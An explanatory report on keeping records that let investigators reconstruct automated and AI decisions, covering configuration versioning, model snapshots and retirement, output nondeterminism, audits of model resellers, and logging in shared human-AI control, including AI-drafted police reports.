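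Prompts are also only one of the settings that affect a model's output. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the programming tool to three changes, none of them to the underlying models. From 4 March to 7 April, the tool's default setting reduced how much the models reasoned before answering. From 26 March to 10 April, a fault kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for an hour. From 16 to 20 April, a line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Because each change affected different users at different times, together they looked like a vague, general decline. A customer who logged only the model's name would have had no record of any of these changes.

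### Dependencies that nobody declared

Anthropic's tool changed while the model stayed the same. The files that code relies on can also change while the code stays the same. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured how often such changes leave an organisation with test results that no longer describe its system.

Researchers have studied projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool for managing pipelines. For each stage of a pipeline, such as training or testing a model, programmers list the inputs and settings it depends on. If nothing on the list has changed, DVC reuses the stored result instead of running the stage again. If the list is incomplete, DVC can reuse an outdated result. Suppose the university's test of its occupancy model reads a file that defines a "full room", and nobody has listed that file. If staff changed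 the definition, DVC would still present the old test result as current.

In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla collected 714 public pipelines and examined 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) without running the pipelines. One program worked out which stages DVC would have rerun after each commit, and another traced the code and settings that each stage actually referred to. They counted a result as stale if that code or those settings had changed but DVC would have kept the old result.

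They also defined when an old test result is valid evidence for a new release. The result must be an unexpired pass signed by an authorised signer. The test's requirements, the system's intended use and the hash of every declared input must be unchanged. A program that enforced these conditions stopped eight of nine staged faults and manipulations. It missed a change to an undeclared input, which no check of declared inputs can detect. In the real project histories, the program let through all 1,237 commits with stale results.

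The table compares four rules for deciding what to run again. The last column also counts changes to the files that specify a project's software libraries.

| Rule | Stages run again | Commits with a stale result | Including library changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inputs only (DVC) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus library files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
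| Everything, after any undeclared change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The problem affected 31 per cent of the pipelines at least once. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 of the flagged commits by hand, 36 had a real undeclared dependency, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. One of those 14 changes was a rewritten system prompt. This suggests that about 1.2 per cent of all commits kept a result that was probably wrong. Stages that evaluate a model were the most exposed, and their results are the ones an organisation would show an auditor.

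The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses one affected pipeline to value homes. On 24 January 2024, staff corrected a line in the script that evaluates the valuations. The line had capped every estimate at 1, when it should have raised zero and negative estimates to 1. The script was not on the list of declared inputs, so DVC would have reused the old statistics on how uniform and fair the valuations were. DVC would have reused stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when staff added the scripts to the list, and in none of the next 141. The office may have rerun the evaluation by other means.

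Many public pipelines are course exercises or personal projects, and companies may be more or less careful. Some stale results would also have disappeared before anyone relied on them, because a commit is not a release. The tracing program misses files whose names a pipeline generates only while running, so the true rate could be higher. There is little evidence that the results changed. Of 40 flagged cases that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to run, only three gave usable comparisons, and the output differed in one.

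### Versioned configuration

The direct remedy for the overwritten threshold is to give settings the same kind of history as code. For the university this would take four steps:

1. Staff keep every setting in a repository or a bitemporal table, so the change of 14 April no longer overwrites the limit of 1,000 ppm.
2. A program combines the site's defaults with the exceptions for each room, and saves the values that result.
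3. The program gathers code, settings, flags, prompts and library versions into a bundle and computes its hash, which serves as the bundle's identifier.
4. The controller writes this identifier into its log with every decision.

The investigator can then start from the log entry for 08:00 on 3 March, look up the bundle and find 1,000 ppm. For a language model, the system must also save the finished prompt, with the template filled in, and settings such as the amount of reasoning. If thousands of requests share the same finished prompt, the system can store the text once and log its hash for each request.

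This works only if the bundle is complete. A program can trace imported code automatically. In the DVC study, this removed most stale results and added under two percentage points more computing. But it will miss a spreadsheet that the controller reads from a shared drive, and the repository won't show a number that an operator types directly into a controller. The university could disable such edits, or have each controller send its settings every night so that staff can look for differences.

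### A record of each deployment

A deployment record shows which bundle went to which machine, when the installation began and ended, and who or what started it. The machine should then report the hash of what it is running, because the installer's log records only what the installer tried to do. At Knight, comparing the deployment records with the reported hashes before 1 August would have shown that seven machines matched and one didn't. The SEC similarly concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the losses.

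Machines need to report their settings again after every restart, because a controller that loses power may return to its factory settings. Removing a version also counts as a deployment. When a company introduces a change gradually, two users may get different versions at the same time, and only a version identifier in each decision's log can show which version each user got.

Matching hashes show that machines run the same code, but that code may be wrong. After Knight's staff removed the new version, a perfect deployment record would have shown that all eight servers matched, even though each could start Power Peg. The fault was the combination of old code and a flag that other parts of the system were still sending.

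### Approvals and reasons

The threshold's history shows that it fell from 1,000 to 900 ppm on 14 April but doesn't give the reason, which could matter a great deal to the inquiry. If staff lowered the limit because of the complaints in March, they presumably thought the old one had left rooms stuffy. If they were following new guidance, or testing how much energy extra ventilation would use, the change is little evidence of how stuffy the rooms were in March.

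A useful change record shows who requested the change and why, what evidence and tests support it, and who approved it. It should also include the identifier of the approved bundle, so that an investigator can check whether staff installed what the approver saw. Software can enforce the approval step by refusing to install any unapproved bundle.

People sometimes get around such controls, as happened at xAI in May 2025. An xAI employee had already changed Grok's instructions in February without asking anyone for confirmation, according to Newsday. Reviewers can also approve a change without understanding its effect. The fault that deleted earlier reasoning in Anthropic's tool passed several human and automated reviews, and the line limiting the length of answers passed weeks of testing. Only a broader set of tests, run with individual lines of the prompt removed, revealed a 3 per cent drop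 in one evaluation. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to this prompt, and has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit.

An approval log also omits decisions to leave things unchanged. Nobody had to approve keeping Power Peg on Knight's servers from 2003 to 2012, and nobody at the university signs a form each year to keep the limit at 1,000 ppm.

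### Logic that people and machines can both read

Even a complete history may be hard to use if the rule is buried in thousands of lines of code. Decision Model and Notation, a standard from the industry consortium Object Management Group, lets an organisation write rules as tables that a manager can read and software can execute. The ventilation rule in March would look like this:

| Row | CO2 | Forecast | Damper |
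|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 ppm or more | Any | Open |
| 2 | Any | 50 people or more | Open |
| 3 | Below 1,000 ppm | Below 50 people | Shut |

An author using the notation has to settle points that prose leaves open. A reading of 1,100 ppm with a forecast of 60 people matches both row 1 and row 2, and the standard requires the table to specify what happens in that case. The author can choose the policy "any", which permits overlapping rows if they give the same result. The table also makes it easy to see that no row covers a sensor that sends no reading. If the software logs the table's version and the row that applied, the entry for 3 March would list row 3.

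Decision tables are less suited to equipment that reacts continuously, with timers and feedback. *Modelica Meets ASHRAE*, by Wetter, Chen and colleagues, describes the Control Description Language, which is designed for such equipment in buildings. According to the paper, designers today typically specify controls in an untested, ambiguously worded Word document of 20 to 50 pages. A contractor interprets it and writes the program, often reusing pieces of earlier projects. The university's description of its ventilation logic may therefore differ from the logic in its controllers.

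In the new language, a designer builds the logic from standard blocks, such as one that adds two numbers, and connects the output of one to the input of the next. ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and ventilation engineers, has made the language its Standard 231, which calls for commercial programming tools to import and export logic in this form. ASHRAE's *Standards Actions* (2025) announced a second public review of the draft as recently as June 2025. Once suppliers support the standard, the university could export the logic after each change and keep a copy that does not depend on one supplier's software.

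Engineers can also use an exported specification to test the real controller. They record the controller's inputs and outputs, run the specification on the same inputs, and check that the two sets of outputs agree within a chosen tolerance. Wetter and colleagues point out that this tests only whether the controller follows the specification. It doesn't show whether 1,000 ppm was a sensible limit or whether the damper's motor worked.

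The comparison is also harder when the correct output depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a controller opens the damper at 1,000 ppm and shuts it only below 800, to stop it from moving constantly. At 900 ppm, the correct position depends on whether the damper was already open. Many building systems cannot record such starting conditions, so engineers have to ignore the first part of each comparison until the effect of those conditions fades. Some blocks may also contain a supplier's compiled code, in which case the university can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot read the rule.

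Neither notation helps much with a system prompt. The instruction not to fear offending people was easy to read, but nobody could have predicted from its wording what Grok would post. xAI found the lines responsible by experiment, and repeating such an experiment later requires both the same prompt and the same model.

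## Which model version produced the output

When staff replaced the university's occupancy model on 20 May, they kept its name. If the March log contains only the words "occupancy model", the investigator can't tell that the forecasts of 40 and 55 people came from two different models.

### What a product name leaves out

Names such as "occupancy model", Gemini and ChatGPT belong to products, and suppliers change a product while its name stays the same. A particular output comes from a combination of parts, and a change to any of them can change the result:

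| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets, often billions of them | A retrained model forecasts 55 people instead of 40 |
| Tokeniser | Splits text into tokens, the short pieces a language model works with | The same complaint reaches the model as different tokens |
| Preprocessing | Turns raw data into the model's inputs | "Expected occupants" starts to include staff |
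| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the weights and calculations keep | Coarser rounding tips a close choice between two words |
| Serving software and hardware | Run the calculations and share the work between processors | An update adds the same numbers in a different order |
| Sampling settings | Control random choices between possible words | The same question gets a different answer |
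| Retrieved material | Documents that the system looks up and adds to a request | A revised manual leads to different advice |

Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, lists several of these parts, along with the version of the training data. When a model's output determines the next step, Alnasir says the record should identify at least the model version, the input, the threshold and the resulting action.

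The parts also have to match each other. For example, an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model, may work badly with any model except the one it was designed for. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that no tool enforces such pairings. A mismatch tends to make the answers worse without causing a crash, so there may be no error message to show when the change happened.

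The interface used to reach a model can also affect its output. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* reports that fine-tuned models, which customers had trained further on their own examples, behaved differently when requests came through a newer interface, possibly because the two interfaces add different formatting markers to the text. If a log records the correct model name but not the interface, people reading it can't tell whether the interface changed.

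The university runs its occupancy model itself, so it can add the model file and the preprocessing code to the bundle whose hash the controller logs with every decision. The hash for 3 March would then differ from the one in September, and the investigator would know at once that something had changed. An organisation that rents a model from a provider never receives the file, so it can't compute this hash and has to rely on the model's name.

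### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

Customers of a hosted model send requests to the provider's computers through an API, an interface between programs, and each request names a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed set of weights. Others are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. Google Cloud offers aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. According to Google's change log for the Gemini API, the alias "gemini-flash-latest" switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. If a dispatch tool logged only the alias, its records would not show the May switch.

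A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the newest dated snapshot, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation, and says it is a common misconception that the new names move to later versions. OpenAI lists two dated snapshots of one speech model, from March and December 2025, beside a single undated name. A log that records only the undated name does not show which snapshot a customer used.

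An exact name can also lead to a different model. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Applications that requested the old model kept working, but unless they recorded the redirection, their logs list Gemini 3.7 Flash for output that Gemini 3.8 Flash produced. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to its retired models fail with an error instead. This causes more trouble for whoever runs the application but makes the record much more reliable, because no other model can produce output under the old name.

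Retirement often comes before an inquiry would. The snapshots below have dates in their names, which gives a rough measure of how long customers could use them:

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Retirement date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
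| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

An organisation that used Claude Opus 4 for a decision in March 2026 could no longer rerun that decision with the same model through Anthropic's API that September. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. A fine-tuned OpenAI model stops working when its base model is shut down, even though the customer supplied the training examples. Organisations can have a program check the shutdown date that OpenAI publishes for each model, and use the notice period to rerun important cases.

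Some models may remain available after these dates. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some developers after a shutdown, and Amazon's cloud service sets its own retirement dates for Claude models. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, though customers can't currently use them. Providers can also restrict access before a model retires. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them, so an outside expert with a new account might not be able to test a model that the organisation under investigation still runs.

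### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even if an investigator reaches the right snapshot and sends it the same request, the answer may differ from the one in the file.

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour high-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*). If the only two candidates score 2 and 1, the first has a 73 per cent chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88 per cent chance at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

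Customers could once ask for repeatable choices by sending a seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. Microsoft describes this as a best effort and does not guarantee identical results. Such controls seem to be disappearing. A developer notes in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so old requests that set a temperature return an error under that version until someone edits them.

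A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but outputs can still vary because computers round numbers as they calculate. This rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

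*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes the varying order mainly to how servers batch requests, not to parallel processors finishing at different times, as many engineers believe. A server groups requests from many customers into batches, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up long sums. Given the same batch, the server would produce the same scores. But customers can't control or see how many other people are using the service at that moment, so to them the scores vary unpredictably.

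To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Because each token affects the ones after it, a single different token can change the rest of the answer.

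The researchers then switched to routines that add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new routines, which the researchers had not fully optimised. An operator that runs its own model can decide whether repeatable answers are worth this delay, but customers of a hosted service depend on the provider's choice.

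The experiment shows that an investigator cannot tell whether a model has changed by comparing two answers word for word. No answer appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two answers picked at random from the same unchanged model would match less than 8 per cent of the time. Anyone who took a mismatch as proof of a new model would be wrong in more than nine of ten such comparisons. An organisation that needs to know what a language model wrote on a past date therefore has to save the text.

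Neither cause can plausibly explain the gap between 40 and 55 people. An ordinary forecasting model makes no random choices once trained, and rounding normally changes its result only many places after the decimal point. Rounding could still move the damper in a rare borderline case, such as when one run gives 49.9999999 people and another gives 50. For a difference of 15 people, the investigator should suspect different inputs, different preprocessing or a different model.

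### Testing whether a service runs the model it claims

Because answers vary anyway, a test for a changed model has to compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only the text of the answers. It compares a sample from the service with a sample from a trusted copy of the model:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to both and collects several answers to each.
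2. A program scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. It adds the average similarity within the first sample to that within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with two samples from the trusted copy, to find out how large a result chance alone would produce.

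If both samples come from the same model, the terms in step 3 roughly cancel. The result is positive if answers resemble others in their own sample more than those in the other sample. Gao and colleagues set the limit so that an unchanged model would fail the test 5 per cent of the time.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered, either by rounding the weights to fewer digits or by adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker against the mildest rounding, from 32 to 16 bits per number. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a swap between unrelated models but caught swaps between close relatives in the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

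In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one provider, against the weights that Meta had published. Eleven differed, far more than the one or two that a 5 per cent error rate would produce by chance. Some differed from Meta's version more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test could not determine the cause, which might have been a cheaper number format, a faulty setting or a deliberate substitution.

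Closed models are harder to check because nobody outside the provider has the weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks what it calls shadow APIs against the providers' official services. These unofficial resellers offer models such as GPT-5 at lower prices or in countries where the official service is unavailable, and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 academic papers, and audited eight models at each of three popular ones, 24 endpoints in all.

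The main tool, LLMmap, sends questions that models tend to answer differently, then finds the known model with the closest answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model that the reseller advertised. At two resellers, for example, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4, a small open model. Three other endpoints matched the advertised model but gave answers unusually far from the official ones.

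To check their methods, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three with the advertised model and three with a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model as a substitute in 3 per cent of trials and missed a substitute in 5 per cent. The equality test had a similar rate of false alarms, 4.67 per cent, but missed 18.67 per cent of substitutes. At these rates, false alarms would account for at most about one of the 11 failures. The true error rates are probably higher, though, because the substitutes copied patterns the audit had already found.

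A matching fingerprint did not guarantee matching performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent on questions from a US medical licensing exam through Google's official service, but about 37 per cent through all three resellers, even though LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at each one. At one reseller, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points below the official service in a mathematics contest, yet it passed the fingerprint check, and the equality test on the same contest found no difference. The resellers may have run the right weights with other settings, for instance by cutting the model's reasoning short, but the audit did not establish the cause.

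A customer who checks a service with a single ordinary benchmark can also miss a substitution. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, while the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6 per cent. Only the mathematics contest separated the two models clearly, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 3.3 per cent and GPT-4o mini 14.4 per cent.

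These results apply to three resellers during one period and are not evidence that OpenAI or Google misname their own models. Hardware might provide stronger assurance. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of open-model services by Cai and colleagues, who evaluated trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that can certify which software is running in them.

Such tests examine the service only as it is on the day, so a test in September can't establish what a hosted model was in March unless someone saved answers in March. Gao and colleagues note that the reference sample can come from the same service at an earlier date. An organisation could send 25 fixed prompts ten times each on the first day of every month and save the answers. If someone later disputed a decision made on 3 March, the organisation could compare the samples from 1 March and 1 April. A difference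 would show that the service had changed between those dates, but not on which day or in what way.

### Why training history is hard to recover

If the university has kept both versions of its occupancy model, the investigator can run them and get 40 and 55 again. This confirms which model made the March forecast but doesn't explain why the forecasts differ. The new model may have been trained on another year of data, or on the corrected CO2 readings, or on a timetable in which students are counted differently. Its weights are a long list of numbers, with no record of the data used to produce them.

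An auditor can often rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the result is identical, but repeating a large model's training usually gives different weights, partly because training involves random choices. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an auditor who can't reproduce a model exactly also can't confirm that it came from the process its makers describe. A hash can't confirm this either, because it shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash.

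The data and earlier models used to build a model can also be lost. A data supplier may change its cleaning procedure without announcing a new version, so the same download contains different data a year later. Developers also build models from other models, by training them further, merging them or using one to teach another, and several organisations may have carried out the earlier steps. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, current software records only part of this ancestry.

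Developers can keep much more of this history if they start before training. An experiment tracker logs each training run, and a model registry stores the finished models under version numbers, ideally with a link to the run that produced each one. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) looks at five widely used tools: MLflow, Weights & Biases, Neptune AI, Comet and DVC, the tool from the study of stale results. All five can record data and model versions, as well as hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for training. The tools are not designed to record how developers cleaned the data or why they selected certain inputs.

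These gaps could hide the cause of a bad forecast from the occupancy model. Suppose an engineer removed all days with fewer than ten people in the building because they looked like holidays. The new model would be trained without data from a nearly empty building and might forecast too many people on quiet days. A tracker would show a new version of the data, but might not show why the engineer made it. Vonderhaar and colleagues recommend recording each preprocessing step and the choice of inputs, along with the person responsible and the date.

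They also showed that a complete record can be enough to rebuild a simple model. They used a library called yProv4ML to save the data and preparation steps for a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They then removed empty entries, standardised the input and calculated the line again in Microsoft Excel, and got the same formula. If the university's model is this simple, good notes could be enough to rebuild it after its file is lost. For a large neural network, the university would have to keep the weights as well.

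### How much a replay can show

If the university has deleted the old model, staff may suggest rerunning past decisions with the new one and comparing the results with the logged decisions. If all of them matched, staff would treat the new model as a fair substitute for the old one.

A modest number of matching cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the new model would change the decision in 2 per cent of all cases. Each replayed case then has a 98 per cent chance of showing no difference. For 100 independent cases, the chance that none shows a difference is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. So roughly one such replay in eight would make the models look identical. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one difference, staff need enough cases to bring 0.98ⁿ down to 0.05 or less, which takes 149. Rarer differences need many more:

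| Share of cases that differ | Chance that 100 cases show no difference | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The university makes 500 decisions a day, so even 2,995 cases would take only six days of records. But the calculation assumes that cases are independent, and successive decisions about the same room are not. During an hour-long lecture, the controller may make several decisions with almost the same inputs, and replaying all of them adds little to replaying one. Staff should instead draw cases at random from different rooms, weeks and times of day. They should also add cases with forecasts near 50 people, where a small change is most likely to move the damper, and report these separately because they would inflate the overall rate.

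Staff also have to decide what counts as a difference. A forecast that rises from 20 people to 30 shows that the model has changed, but the damper stays shut either way. With a language model, the same snapshot may give different answers on two occasions, so a replay can show differences even when nobody has replaced anything. To distinguish this variation from the effect of a replacement, staff need to know how often the old model's answers varied between identical runs, which they can measure only while they still have access to that model.

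Even if the new model matched the old one on every one of thousands of other decisions, it could still differ on the disputed one, as it does for 3 March at 08:00. If the controller logged the original forecast of 40, the investigator can establish without replaying anything that the controller followed its rule. To find out why the model forecast 40, for example by changing one input at a time, the investigator needs the old model.

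### What customers and providers can each record

A customer of a hosted model can keep a good record of what went in and what came out, but most of what happened in between is known only to the provider:

| A customer can record | Only the provider can record |
|---|---|
| The model name in the request and any name in the reply, with the time, platform and API version | The snapshot that handled the request, and the hash of its weights |
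| The finished prompt, all settings and any passages the customer's system retrieved | Hidden instructions and formatting markers that the provider added |
| The full output, and any request number | What the provider's router and safety filters did with the request |
| A code for the provider's configuration, if the service supplies one | The numerical precision, software, hardware and batch size |
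| Answers to fixed test prompts at regular intervals | The training data, training runs and later changes |

The code in the fourth row can be useful even though customers can't decipher it. Microsoft's service sends a "system fingerprint" with the model's reply to identify the configuration that produced it. If the fingerprint differs between March and September, the customer knows that Microsoft changed something and can ask what it was.

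Anthropic does not change the weights behind a model name, but its updates to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. If a customer notices an unexpected change while the model name stays the same, Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause. Customers can save outputs from before and after the change, but only Anthropic can match them to a particular update.

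The university provides its own occupancy model, so it can record everything in both columns. Staff have to save the old model, its preprocessing code and its software libraries before they install the replacement on 20 May, which is nearly four months before anyone opens an inquiry.

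## What people, automated systems and AI agents each did

The investigator can use the original readings, the limits then in force and the old model to work out what the controller should have done at 08:00 on 3 March. This doesn't establish that the controller was in charge of the damper. A caretaker could have switched it to manual the evening before, and the log entry would still have been "shut".

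### How people and software share control

Duranti describes systems with shared control, in which people and software either act at the same time or take turns. Simultaneous actions may be separate, as when a driver steers while cruise control holds the speed, or they may overlap, as when the driver also presses the accelerator. Overlapping actions can conflict, so designers have to decide whether the person or the software can override the other. When people and software take turns, designers must settle where the boundary lies, what happens in an emergency and who decides when to hand over control.

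People do some things that the system doesn't record. If an occupant opens a window, the CO2 level falls, and anyone who reads only the controller's log will attribute the drop to the ventilation system.

Cameron and Hamidzadeh (2025), in *Preserving paradata for accountability of semi-autonomous AI agents in dynamic environments*, argue that responsibility is easiest to trace when either a person or the software controls everything. It is hardest to trace in mixed systems that work under time pressure, because these don't wait for a person's approval. They combine human and machine inputs from moment to moment, and often process the data without keeping it. Cameron and Hamidzadeh recommend documenting such a system as a set of smaller ones, each controlled by either a person or software, and recording what passes between them.

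### What to log, and when

Their proposal builds on InterPARES researchers' mid-2000s study of VanMap, the City of Vancouver's online map. City officials used the map to make decisions, but its data kept changing and it had no way to keep old versions. The study suggests that the two most important moments in such a system are when its data changes and when someone acts on what it shows.

A car or a surgical tool produces far more data than a city map, and storing all of it may slow the system down. Cameron and Hamidzadeh therefore suggest sampling the data at the sensors' measurement rate or a fraction of it, and keeping a fuller record whenever the system makes a meaningful decision. One way to detect such a decision is to set a threshold that marks a departure from the steady state. Each record should link the inputs and processing to the resulting action and identify the person or software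 responsible. Continuous recording, which Duranti also recommends, suits small but important facts, such as who has control.

Cameron and Hamidzadeh add that a decision to change nothing can also be worth recording. In the ventilation case, for example, a logger that wrote an entry only when the damper moved would have had no entry for 08:00.

IEEE 1616.1, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in June 2023, covers logging in cars that can drive themselves in at least some conditions. The car must log each time the automated system starts or stops, why it returned control to the driver, and events such as emergency manoeuvres, component failures and crashes. Each entry has a time stamp, so that an investigator can tell whether the driver or the system had control at any moment in the past three months.

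Cameron and Hamidzadeh point out gaps in the standard. The only driver action it requires a record of is taking control, and it relies on the car's separate crash recorder for the rest. It covers the immediate cause of an event but not the processing that led to it, and it doesn't require video. It also excludes cars that drivers must supervise constantly, even though driver and automated system share control most closely in those cars.

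The record of a handover needs more than one time stamp. Suppose a car alerts its driver to take over at 10:00:00 and the driver takes the wheel at 10:00:08. If the log contains only the later time, nobody can tell that the driver took eight seconds to respond, or whether the warning came early enough.

### Three meanings of "approved"

Suppose the university's log for 4 March includes the line "09:16, damper override, approved". The caretaker may have read the request and pressed a button, or a rule may approve every override shorter than two hours. An AI agent could also have approved it while logged in to the caretaker's account. Each possibility calls for different evidence:

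| Who or what approved | What the log should add | What an investigator could then check |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The individual's identity, the information on the screen, when the request opened and when the person decided | Whether the person had the relevant facts and time to read them |
| A rule | The rule's version and the condition that the request met | Whether the rule applied to this request |
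| An agent | The model version, its instructions, the steps it took and the account it used | Whether it had permission, and from whom |

The agent needs its own account. If it uses the caretaker's, even a log with a name in every line will record the agent's actions as the caretaker's. Duranti notes that AI systems are not legal persons under existing frameworks and so can't be responsible authors of their actions. Someone else has to answer for what the agent did, and that may be whoever gave it access, not the caretaker.

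A named person may also have approved a request without reading it. Someone who approves 400 requests in a seven-hour shift has an average of 63 seconds for each, even without breaks. Timestamps in the log can reveal approvals that took two seconds, but a long interval doesn't prove that the person was paying attention. A caretaker who accepts every recommendation may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking it, and a reader can't tell which from the log unless some of the recommendations were wrong.

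### Police reports drafted by AI

Who wrote a sentence in a police report can affect a criminal case. Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to draft a report from the audio, but not the video, recorded by an officer's body camera. The draft contains bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in or delete. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it and copies it into the report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

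In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) examined Axon's manuals and the public records of police agencies. The EFF is a digital-rights group that opposes police use of software to write reports. It found that the only way to tell afterwards which parts of a report came from the software was to rely on the officer's memory. In one of its examples, a suspect says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening. If the final report treats this as agreement, either the software or the officer could have made the mistake.

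The body-camera recording, if the agency keeps it, would show what the suspect said but not whether a person or Draft One misinterpreted it. Running the audio through Draft One again wouldn't settle that either, because the new draft might differ from the first.

At a roundtable, Axon's product manager said that the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version. EFF answered that text written in a word processor has one author, while Draft One's text comes from two sources. EFF's argument seems stronger, because a court may need to know which source produced a sentence. Axon had not replied to a request for clarification when EFF published its findings.

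Axon has also promoted Draft One's audit log as the main way to make the tool's use transparent, but according to EFF, the log reveals little about that use. It records when an officer requests a draft, signs the statement or changes the settings, but includes none of the text. An auditor who wants to know how often a department uses Draft One may have to open officers' logs one by one.

Some police departments could not list the reports written with Draft One, Axon's AI tool. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One". When the police in Frederick, Colorado, had trouble answering a request for these reports, an Axon representative first told them that no filter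 existed, then exported the list from Axon's internal tracking, a record the department itself did not have.

California's SB 524, signed in October 2025, requires police to disclose when they use AI to write a report and to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it processed. While the bill was pending, EFF concluded that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with it.

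With the first draft, a defence lawyer can see which sentences the officer added, changed or left alone. An unchanged sentence is still hard to interpret, because the officer may have checked it or never read it. Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had, at least three times, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

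Tesla had the data from a fatal crash but for years told the victims' lawyers that it did not. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle and the couple beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. McGee said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up his phone.

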